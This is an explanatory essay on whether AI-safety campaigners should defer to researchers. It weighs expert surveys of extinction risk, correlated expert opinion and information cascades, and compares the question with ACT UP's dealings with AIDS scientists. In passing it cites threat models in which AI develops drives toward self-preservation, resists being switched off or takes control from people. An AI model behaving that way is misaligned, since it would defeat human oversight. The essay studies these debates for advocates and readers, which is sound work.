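# Should activists defer to researchers on AI risk?

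## What activists are asked to defer on, and to whom

Since 2023, several groups have campaigned for governments to regulate or halt the development of the most capable AI systems. Many of them demand a halt, known as a pause, usually through an international agreement. They worry mainly about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. They expect it to come mainly from superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. AI researchers, the people who publish on AI systems or build them, disagree about how large the risk is and what would reduce it. Campaigners therefore have to decide how far to adopt researchers' judgement, and what to do while the researchers disagree.

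Some people close to the field tell activists to wait. A critic writing in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, on a forum that many people in AI safety read, argued that imitating the climate movement is "extremely premature" because there is no scientific consensus on AI safety like the one on climate change. The critic compared it to an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-nineteenth century. In September 2025, Leicht's *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. Leicht thinks an organised popular movement would put at risk AI safety's two political assets, real public sympathy and high credibility among experts.

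Others answer that waiting is itself a political choice. The head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, wrote in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that "We already know enough to act", and that more study of risks already understood well enough becomes "a form of avoidance". Officials keep making decisions in the meantime. According to figures the post cites from the watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, senior European Commission staff held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. The writer runs an organisation that does advocacy and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly, and also grants that open questions need more research. Much of the dispute is therefore over whether the size of the risk is still uncertain enough to justify delaying a decision.

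Some campaigners protest even though they admit that many questions are unresolved. *The International PauseAI Protest*, a notice for a demonstration in seven countries in October 2023, listed seven "crucial considerations" about a pause, including how hard it is to align AI (to make it pursue what people intend). Its writer expressed confidence about only one of them.

### The groups and their methods

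People in the field distinguish between an inside game and an outside game. The inside game is seeking change through private work with companies and officials. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes advocates who take safety jobs at AI companies or positions in government or at think tanks. The outside game is public pressure through protests, hunger strikes and visible campaigns.

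For most of its history, the AI safety community (the researchers, policy staff and funders who work on catastrophic risk from AI) played an "inside game", trying to influence decision-makers directly. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes this as a deliberate decision to leave the public out. By the count of CeSIA's head, American AI governance still has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The inside game produced results, including President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump rescinded it.

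Six organisations come up repeatedly in the argument over deference:

- The Future of Life Institute published the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause, and later a call for a ban on superintelligence that drew 100,000 signatures, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*.
- The Center for AI Safety organised the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Sam Altman of OpenAI, other company heads and prominent academics signed.
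- PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in May 2023, is a network of national chapters that campaigns for a global pause, and its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, as Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports.
- PauseAI US, under Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation with the same demand, and PauseAI has withdrawn its endorsement of it in a quarrel over attacks on people's character, which commenters debate at length in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.
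- ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture, runs advertising campaigns and briefs lawmakers on extinction risk, 279 of them by March 2026 on the count of Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*.
- Stop AI, which two former PauseAI activists launched in 2024, practises the civil disobedience that PauseAI forbids, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, as Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* recounts.

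### Facts, policy and tactics

To defer is to adopt someone else's judgement because of who they are, without checking their reasons. A campaigner who works through the technical arguments and finds them sound agrees with the researchers but has not deferred to them. Most volunteers cannot check every point, and they can defer on three separate matters: facts (how large the risk is), policy (which measures would reduce it) and tactics (how to campaign).

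PauseAI invites activists to defer to researchers on facts. Its *Theory of Change* says that 86% of AI researchers believe the control problem, keeping AI systems under human control, "is real and important". A volunteer who takes the danger seriously because of that figure is deferring to those researchers. But the figure alone doesn't justify a campaign for a pause, because a researcher can think the problem is real and important, put the chance of extinction very low (estimates vary widely), and oppose a pause.

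PauseAI partly defers to others on policy. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes write of their organisation, "We don’t typically write policy". PauseAI leaves briefings and drafts mainly to specialists at groups such as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they see its job as building the public support that would let a proposal pass. But PauseAI chose its central demand, the pause, itself, as the measure its leaders think would most directly gain time.

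ControlAI refuses to defer on tactics. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), the originator of its lobbying plan recalls that many policy experts warned against raising extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation with politicians, and that some recommended "current issues" instead. "They were wrong", the post says, citing as evidence 112 British lawmakers who backed the campaign. Commenters disputed how much a lawmaker's signature is worth. But the same writer relies on researchers for the facts, showing lawmakers the Center for AI Safety's statement, with its list of eminent signatories, more often than any other evidence.

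That combination is coherent, because the people who know most about AI are not experts in persuasion. Social scientists have at least tried to measure what persuades people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) reports a randomised trial by Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. Extinction did worst at making them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. A campaigner could defer to AI researchers that extinction is possible and to Social Change Lab that it makes a poor opening line. However, the trial tested the general public, and ControlAI could fairly reply that a lawmaker in a private briefing is a different audience.

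The forum critic's objection looks weaker once questions of fact are separated from questions of tactics. The critic argues that protest is premature because researchers have reached no consensus, but the second claim doesn't establish the first on its own. To connect them, the critic says that talking about existential risk outside an AI company's office will not convince passers-by. That may well be true, but AI researchers have no special knowledge of passers-by. Someone could instead argue that it is wrong to demand costly measures before researchers agree. That is a moral claim, and a campaigner who thinks the uncertainty is itself a reason to stop AI development will reject it.

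Policy and tactics are harder to separate. PauseAI US asks for a treaty but expects most of its effect to come from making more moderate safety measures politically possible. If an expert tells the group that such a treaty is unlikely, that is a good reason to doubt that one will happen, but a much weaker reason to stop asking for it.

### Which researchers

"Follow the research community" is clear advice only if that community shares a view, but the phrase covers people who often disagree. It can mean AI researchers in general (most of whom do not work on safety), safety researchers, or the policy specialists who study and draft rules for AI.

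For a long time, AI researchers generally kept their distance from safety researchers. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed the people working on existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compares the feeling to being suspicious of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". An activist who deferred to AI researchers as a whole in those years would have found little reason to campaign.

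Safety researchers also disagree with one another. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarizes interviews with 17 safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive and what could go wrong. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to it than expected. Seventeen interviews from 2024 cannot establish how common each view is in the field today, but they show that a campaigner who wants to follow safety researchers has to choose which ones.

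Policy specialists may not state their private views in public documents. CeSIA's head describes a joint submission by around ten civil society organisations to an international consultation. The final text named no specific risk because its drafters feared that officials would otherwise dismiss the letter unread. CeSIA declined to sign. A campaigner who read that text as a guide to the facts would think its backers were less worried than they were, and would unknowingly adopt their decision about tactics.

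Deferring to experts on tactics can also mean campaigning more. In a survey at a February 2026 summit, cited by CeSIA's head, AI safety leaders put advocacy, policy and governance at the top of the field's priorities. Activists who deferred to Leicht instead would refuse to help build a popular movement at all.

In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore also questions safety researchers' independence from AI companies, asking listeners to imagine climate activists and oil executives who "all hung out together and dated". Safety researchers and company staff mix in much the same way. This is a fair reason to discount a researcher's advice to go easy on the companies, since the researcher may depend on them for a salary or access to models, but a weaker reason to discount the same researcher's warning that the companies' products are dangerous.

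### Scientific norms and the needs of a campaign

Suppose a campaigner has settled which researchers to follow. Researchers still work under rules that suit a campaign badly. The sociologist Robert Merton set out the classic account of those rules, and Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, named four norms:

- Universalism: researchers judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it.
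- Communism: findings belong to the scientific community, and researchers share them.
- Disinterestedness: scientific institutions keep researchers' private interests from deciding what counts as a result. As Hillmert (2021), in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, stresses, Merton meant a feature of the institution and not a personal virtue.
- Organised scepticism: researchers suspend judgement while they examine a belief by evidence and logic. Merton's own passage on this norm, which *Organized ! Scepticism !! 2019 !!!* reprints, notes that the habit has periodically brought science into conflict with other institutions.

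These are ideals. BITSS's *Merton’s norms and the Scientific Ethos* notes that Merton inferred them from scientists' common practices and attitudes. No formal code sets them out, but they still explain much of how researchers talk. A researcher who gives a wide range for the risk, lists the assumptions behind it and changes the figure a year later has done the job properly.

A campaigner who suspended judgement would soon lose supporters. Da Rui and Fournes write that a movement cannot rally behind a hedged portfolio of policies and needs "one clear, defensible demand". They draw on Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, who held that political leaders notice a movement when it displays worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, none of which suspended judgement conveys. CeSIA's head adds that researchers are rewarded for novelty, but repetition is more effective in governance, because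 officials begin to act when several people independently press the same point. It also helps to tell officials that a respected person agrees.

Universalism rules out that last kind of argument, and deference has the same form. A layperson who defers accepts a claim because of who made it, which a researcher judging a colleague's paper is not supposed to do. The best defence of lay deference is that when researchers have tested a claim hard against one another's criticism, their agreement is evidence for it, even to someone who cannot follow the tests. If they have not yet done so, the layperson has much less reason to defer.

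Revising demands causes the most trouble. Leicht argues that nobody yet knows which AI policies will prove useful, so a movement that wants useful ones will have to keep changing its demands. According to Leicht, a campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or for a fixed threshold of computing power, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Movements struggle to change course because members who joined for one demand can see a new one as a betrayal. Leicht's example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one policy but could not then unite them behind another.

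da Rui and Fournes have an answer of sorts. They treat the pause as an instrument and the prevention of catastrophe as the goal, and say they would back a better instrument if one emerged. Whether thousands of volunteers would switch with them is uncertain. A broad demand, to halt until development is safe, also ages better than a threshold in a statute. But it tells a legislator less about what to enact, and Leicht expects politicians to meet vague public support with rules that satisfy voters and do little about the danger.

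### Connectors and coalitions

Campaigners have organised in two ways while these disagreements last. In the connector model, the organiser links researchers with the public and officials and passes on the researchers' judgement, adding few claims of its own. The Center for AI Safety worked roughly this way with its 2023 statement, whose influence came from its signatories.

In the coalition model, groups with different reasons for concern unite behind a shared demand. PauseAI did this when it joined Pull the Plug, Assemble and other groups in what it billed as the "first-ever coalition march of AI activist groups". Marchers did not have to agree on how likely extinction is.

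## What AI researchers think of the risk, and how much weight that carries

AI researchers also disagree about how likely extinction is. People often quote two large surveys. In one, half of researchers put the risk at 5% or more, and in the other, only 3% named it as their biggest worry. These results don't contradict each other, because the first survey asked how likely extinction is and the second asked what worries researchers most. A campaigner needs to know this before relying on either figure.

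### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The most recent detailed forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. For 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

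The same experts should give extinction a lower figure than these, because humanity could survive the loss of a tenth of its people. But the question also leaves out existential catastrophes in which AI permanently takes control from people without killing many of them. LEAP's panel also includes many people who are not AI researchers. Of the 277 experts who answered the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 97 did research at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists, and 57 worked in industry.

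The estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sound much more alarming. In late 2025, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, assuming business as usual. They still put five risks above 10% if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. But a "catastrophic" outcome could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also counts the collapse of privacy or of democratic norms as catastrophic. It says the experts included risk managers at large companies and government policymakers as well as professors. A campaigner who turned this into "experts see a 10% chance of disaster for humanity by 2030" would be badly misquoting the paper.

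In the largest survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. They give a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey, but the responses they analysed come to 4.3% of the invitations. When asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", about 3% of respondents named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. The team counted worries about alignment and control (4%) and about human disempowerment (1%) separately. Many safety researchers would group both with existential risk, which would bring the total to at most about 8%. The survey also found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

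The paper came out in March 2026, but the team collected the answers in June and July 2024. The 3% therefore reflects opinion from more than two years ago, which is a long time in this field, and may not match what researchers think now.

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The interviewers sought out prominent people, so the result does not show that 80% of the field shares this concern.

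Opinion on policy may be moving too. Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That result is striking for a pause campaign, but it covers only the respondents to one survey, and slowing and stopping are quite different policies.

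The statements that make the news come from individuals. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in Shendruk 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). Days later the safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). The first estimate is well above the median LEAP expert's estimate for a much smaller catastrophe, which is 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050 even with rapid progress.

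### Why experts disagree

One explanation is that many AI researchers have never studied the arguments for catastrophic risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this by emailing 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and received 111 replies. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Respondents fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that people can always turn them off. The other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation.

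Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. It is the standard reply to "we can just turn it off". Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had "heard of" it, which makes the respondents sound more ignorant than they were.)

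People who knew the concept were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, and Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than disagreement. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Part of that 5% may come from the few safety researchers in the sample, who know the vocabulary because they work on AI risk. Field also gave each participant a short passage to read, and the passages arguing that AI is dangerous barely changed anyone's mind. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but one would expect it to have more effect if sceptics mainly lacked information.

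The safety researchers had a gap of their own, since they knew somewhat less than the others about practical machine learning.

### The 2023 survey

For several years the standard figure came from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed the field repeatedly since 2016. In 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the response rate was 15%, and the group paid respondents and did not mention risk in the invitation. A random part of the sample estimated the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

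Half of the respondents answered 5% or less, so for the mean to reach 16.2%, the other half must have averaged at least 27%. Saying that researchers think the risk is 5% leaves out a large group who think it is several times that and another large group who think it is close to zero.

Critics objected to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If others refused for the same reason, the result is too high. AI Impacts has a good reply. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also produced a median of 5%, so the result cannot be due to committed worriers. But this also means that the figure partly reflects the answers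 of people who had at most discussed the matter a few times.

The exact number depends heavily on how the question is asked. AI Impacts gave some respondents narrower versions of the question, and one of those produced a higher median, 10%, even though a narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one that contains it. In a separate experiment mentioned in the FAQ, people first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts notes that nobody seems to have replicated this, and treats its own figures as rough estimates. It ran the survey again in 2024, but the results were still to come when it wrote the FAQ.

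### Whether any of this is a consensus

Most researchers who answer questions about AI risk think the subject deserves serious attention, and this modest view has the broadest support. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and almost all of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed favoured measures to make AI development more transparent. Both samples are small, and people who find the topic interesting are more likely to reply.

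There is no consensus on how large the risk is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) calculated in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. There is also no consensus on regulation, since the interviewees split over whether governments should set "red lines" that AI must not cross. Even if every researcher gave the same probability, this shared guess would not be a scientific consensus, which requires published evidence and criticism.

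Some journalists claim a consensus on the other side. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* states that most AI experts see "no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the entire species", without naming a survey. If "imminent" means within the next few years, the claim is close to what LEAP's experts think, since they put the chance of a much smaller catastrophe by 2030 at 1% even if AI progresses rapidly. But the claim is wrong about what researchers think of extinction risk in general. Half of the respondents in 2023 put the chance at 5% or more, and only 43% of Field's sample agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated.

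Karanam, a member of the London team, drew a similarly unsupported conclusion. The headline of his article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, continues "Our survey suggests not", but the survey question was about people's single greatest worry. A homeowner whose greatest worry is the mortgage may still be concerned about fire and buy insurance against it.

### How an outsider can judge experts

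When experts disagree, a layperson who wants to defer has to choose between them without being able to follow everything they say. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

A novice often cannot tell whether a technical premise is true, but can notice which expert answers the other's objections and which one ignores them. Goldman warned that this test may favour quick debaters. On AI, the worried side does fairly well by this test. It has a developed answer to the objection that we could just switch an AI off, and most of Field's respondents did not know the idea behind that answer. The sceptics do better on evidence. Shendruk argues that extinction probabilities sound scientific but rest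 on no data, and the worried side has no dataset of past AI takeovers to cite. AI Impacts answers that any policy, including leaving AI alone, depends on some guess about the future, so it is better to state the guesses openly. That is a good reason to ask researchers for numbers, but it doesn't make the numbers reliable.

Goldman pointed out that a guru with a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru says provides no more evidence than the guru alone. Agreement adds weight only if the people who agree had some independent ability to notice a mistake. A calculation below shows how quickly a head count loses value when they didn't.

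It is hard to say which credentials qualify someone to judge AI risk. Building AI systems and predicting how societies will cope with them require different skills, which is one reason to include economists on a forecasting panel. People with the most prestigious credentials also disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could endanger civilisation, while LeCun has put the risk at effectively zero.

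**Interests.** Researchers paid by AI companies have a financial reason to play down the danger, and there is some sign that they do. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But in the 2025 interviews, company researchers took explosive growth more seriously than academics did, and in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks for tools to control the pace of AI development. People usually find a warning more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest. A cynic would answer that calling a product dangerous also advertises its power. An outsider can't easily tell which motive dominates, and probably shouldn't heavily discount either the researchers' warnings or their reassurances.

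Most safety researchers entered the field because they already thought AI was dangerous, so their agreement that it is dangerous partly reflects who applied. Their funding and standing also depend on other people sharing the concern. An audience at a public event at Harvard shows how strong self-selection can be. Before the event began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50% on average, roughly three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. (The wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the meantime.) Self-selection can also make other AI researchers look less worried as a group, because a young researcher who becomes convinced that advanced AI will kill people may refuse to help build it.

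Goldman thought an expert's track record was an especially useful test, because a novice who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether a predicted eclipse happened. AI experts have tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress. In an earlier forecasting tournament, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, specialists gave an average probability of 24.6% to advances in AI that then took place. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave them 9.7%.

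The pattern may be continuing. In spring 2026, the median forecast among LEAP's experts was that by the end of the year an AI model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled human up to 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that one model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

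Nobody has, or will ever have, a track record of predicting human extinction. A good record of predicting AI capabilities doesn't show that someone understands the danger, but it does matter indirectly. LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If they underestimate how fast AI will improve, the 10% estimate is the more relevant one.

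### When a hundred opinions count as five

If researchers' estimates of a risk have independent errors, the errors tend to cancel out, and the average of 100 estimates is much more accurate than a typical one. But AI researchers read the same papers, train at the same universities and follow the same arguments online, so they will share some of their errors, and averaging doesn't remove shared errors.

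Statisticians can put a number on this. Let each of n estimates have an error of variance v (a measure of its typical size), and let any two errors have correlation r. The average of the estimates then has an error of variance v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. With k fully independent estimates it would be v / k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

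For 100 researchers whose errors correlate at 0.2, this is 100 / 20.8, or about 4.8. Adding more people hardly helps, because k approaches 1/r, here 5, as n grows. The 2,778 respondents of 2023 would count as just under five. Ten people from separate fields whose errors correlate at only 0.05 would count as about seven.

The 0.2 is an assumption. Nobody knows the true figure for AI researchers, and it is hard to measure because it concerns errors about an event that has not happened. Disagreement among researchers doesn't prove that the figure is low, since their answers can range from 0% to 99% and still all lean too high or too low because of something they have in common. So a survey of thousands is good evidence of what researchers believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right. A second survey of the same people would add little, while agreement from people with different training,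 such as historians of technology or engineers who manage other dangerous systems, would add more.

### How deference goes wrong

Deference itself increases the correlation. Imagine campaigners deciding one after another whether the risk is serious, each having read something with a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer. The first two both get it wrong in 16% of cases (0.4 × 0.4). The third may have read something that points the right way, but sees two people on the other side and sensibly follows them, as does everyone after that. By the time a thousand people have joined, the view appears to rest on a thousand judgements when it rests on only two. Economists call this an information cascade. It is hard to notice from inside because each person is acting reasonably.

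AI safety is a small community where many people know one another, so repeated estimates are easily mistaken for independent ones. A newcomer hears a probability from a respected researcher and repeats it, which adds to somebody else's impression that "everyone here thinks it's about 20%". People also often leave out the conditions when they repeat a figure. "10% if progress is rapid, for the death of a tenth of humanity" can become "experts say 10%" in two retellings. And people who adopt a conclusion without learning the reasons for it can't tell when new evidence has undermined it.

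The usual remedy is for people to distinguish between the impression they form from the arguments alone and the belief they hold after taking other people's opinions into account, and to say which one they are sharing. The second is the one to act on, but only the first gives others new information. It also helps to say whom they are deferring to, so that listeners can notice when ten people are relying on the same source, and to collect opinions privately before any discussion. The 272-expert survey used the Delphi method, which usually collects opinions privately in the first round and then shows participants the group's answers. Answers in later rounds are therefore more considered but less independent.

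A campaign group in which every volunteer works through the technical literature will have little time to campaign. A few members could check the important claims properly and report where they remain unsure, while the rest knowingly defer to them. But if those few all learned the subject from the same people, they may share the same mistakes.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss any expert who disagrees. The correlation of −0.23 in Field's paper leaves most of the scepticism unexplained, so campaigners can't use it to dismiss sceptics as people who haven't done the reading. Sceptics can make the same mistake by writing off safety researchers as a self-selected sect instead of answering them. The interests test is the easiest to abuse. If company researchers are assumed to be protecting the product when they reassure the public and advertising it when they raise the alarm, nothing they could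 say would count as evidence. A discount is fair if a person would set it before hearing which side the expert is on.

Dismissing one camp of experts can change the risk estimate a great deal. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of the experts put the risk at 1% and half at 20%, and a campaigner has no good reason to trust one camp more. Giving both equal weight yields about 10%. The estimate would be 20% if the campaigner ignored the sceptics and 1% if they ignored the worried half.

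### From agreed facts to a policy

A campaigner who defers to researchers about the size of the risk still doesn't know whether to support a pause. The following example uses hypothetical figures chosen for easy arithmetic.

Suppose everyone accepts a 5% chance of human extinction from AI, and that a pause would cut it to 4%. The pause would then save 80 million lives in expectation (0.01 × 8 billion people). But AI might also speed up medicine and reduce poverty, and people would die waiting for those benefits. If each year of delay led to 6 million deaths, the pause would break even at about 13 years (80 million / 6 million). A ten-year pause would be worth it, but a twenty-year pause would lose 120 million lives to save 80 million.

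The 5% matches the 2023 median, but the 4% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. The harm from delay is almost as uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median forecast from LEAP's experts of about 1.1 million fewer deaths in 2050 from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria if AI progress is rapid instead of slow. At 1.1 million lives a year, the pause would break even after about 73 years. That figure covers only three diseases, and slow progress is not the same as a pause, so the true harm could be several times higher. Researchers could in principle estimate all of these numbers more precisely.

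The calculation counted only people alive today, but some people think that extinction is also terrible because of everyone who would never get to live. If 100 billion people would be born in the future if humanity survives, and their lives count equally, the same one-point reduction saves 1.08 billion lives in expectation. The break-even point then moves from 13 years to 180. With every other number unchanged, this one value judgement turns the twenty-year pause from a bad idea into a very good one.

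Knowing how neural networks work does not help anyone decide whether people who do not yet exist should count, a question philosophers have argued about for decades without agreeing. Two campaigners could take all their facts from the same researcher and still disagree about the twenty-year pause, and the researcher would have no special authority to tell either of them they were wrong.

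## AIDS treatment activists, who learned the science and argued with it

In the late 1980s, American AIDS activists refused to defer to researchers about how to test new drugs, and researchers eventually adopted many of their proposals. They are probably the best-known example of laypeople who challenged scientists and were partly right. They also got some of the science wrong, and drug trials exposed several of these mistakes within a few years. The fullest history is *Impure Science* (1996), for which the sociologist Steven Epstein interviewed activists, researchers and officials.

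The main group was ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, which began in New York in 1987. Only one drug against HIV, AZT, was on the market, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually wanted years of trials before it would approve another. On 11 October 1988, more than a thousand protesters gathered at the agency's headquarters in Maryland. Some lay on the ground holding mock tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo. R.I.P." Police arrested two hundred people.

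The protesters wanted immediate access to any drug that had passed Phase I, the first small tests of safety in people, and they wanted the FDA to declare placebo trials unethical. ACT UP had prepared a 35-page handbook explaining how drug approval worked and what was wrong with it. Two weeks after the protest, a small group of activists met FDA officials without the theatrics. David Barr, a lawyer in the group, recalled that they knew better than to go through forty demands and picked about five.

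### How they gained standing with researchers

In *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995), Epstein traces the activists' credibility to four things they did. The first was learning the vocabulary. Mark Harrington, who had studied German critical theory and wrote film scripts, stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for ACT UP's members. Brenda Lein, in San Francisco, took home a foot-high stack of papers about one drug and read it about ten times before it made sense. Activists often began with the protocol (the written plan) of a trial that was recruiting patients and worked back to the biology.

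The activists' early efforts could be poor. The virologist Douglas Richman said he would have punished a medical student for the errors in Harrington's first talk to the federal trial researchers, though he later regarded Harrington as a sophisticated and important contributor. Once activists could follow a technical discussion, researchers found them hard to dismiss, because the norm of universalism holds that scientists should judge a claim on its merits, regardless of who makes it.

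Activists also spoke for the patients whom trials needed. A trial fails if too few people volunteer or if the volunteers ignore the rules. ACT UP knew which trials patients would join and why they broke the rules, so researchers had to deal with the group. But its claim to represent patients was weaker than it looked. Michelle Roland, a San Francisco member, later said, "I never represented 'people with AIDS.' I represented activists." Donald Abrams, a gay AIDS researcher, asked what right the activists had to speak for a community he also belonged to.

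The activists usually paired their moral arguments with methodological ones. In 1989, black and Latino people made up 42% of American adults with AIDS but only 20% of the participants in the main federal trials. Activists called this unfair, because a trial was often the only way to get a promising drug. They added that results from white men might not apply to everyone else, so fairer trials would also be more informative. Researchers who were unmoved by the argument about fairness still had to answer the one about science. White people's share of new participants fell from 82% in 1988 to 56% in 1994.

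Finally, activists took sides in disputes researchers were already having. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a professor of medicine at Yale, had distinguished two kinds of trial. "Fastidious" trials study very similar patients under tight controls to get a clean answer, while "pragmatic" trials study the mixture of patients doctors actually treat. ACT UP argued for pragmatic trials and found that several government statisticians already agreed. Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the federal AIDS trials, picked up a copy of ACT UP's research agenda at a 1989 conference in Montreal. Much of it dismayed her, but she thought many of its proposals were sensible and invited activists to join her working group.

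The activists therefore rarely won against a united profession. On trial design, where they had the most success, some of the relevant experts agreed with them from the start, and many of the reforms they wanted were already standard in cancer research.

Most members of ACT UP never learned this much science. One activist described a meeting around 1990 at which a small core "feverishly" exchanged acronyms while twenty or thirty others sat silently at the back. Those others were still deferring, but to Harrington and a few colleagues instead of researchers.

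### What they changed about trials

ACT UP originally held that it was wrong to give a dying person a placebo. David Byar, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, argued that using a placebo was sometimes the quickest way to get an answer that patients themselves needed. By 1991 Jim Eigo, one of ACT UP's main writers on drug testing, accepted placebos in short trials that addressed an important question.

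The statisticians mostly backed the activists on entry criteria and the use of other medicines. Researchers wanted clean data, so they often turned away people who had abnormal blood tests or had taken other drugs. One New York site screened 150 people with AIDS for trials of a drug called ddI and found three who qualified. Terry Sutton, who was going blind from an infection, could not enter a trial of a drug for it because he had already tried a different one. Byar explained that most such rules were unnecessary. If researchers assign treatments at random, both groups will have similar numbers of people who take other medicines, and the comparison stays fair. But a trial of very different patients may need more of them to detect the same effect.

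In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles endorsing broader entry rules for trials, one by Byar and other statisticians and one by a leading AIDS researcher. The researcher also argued that no one in a trial should go without treatment for the infections that accompany AIDS.

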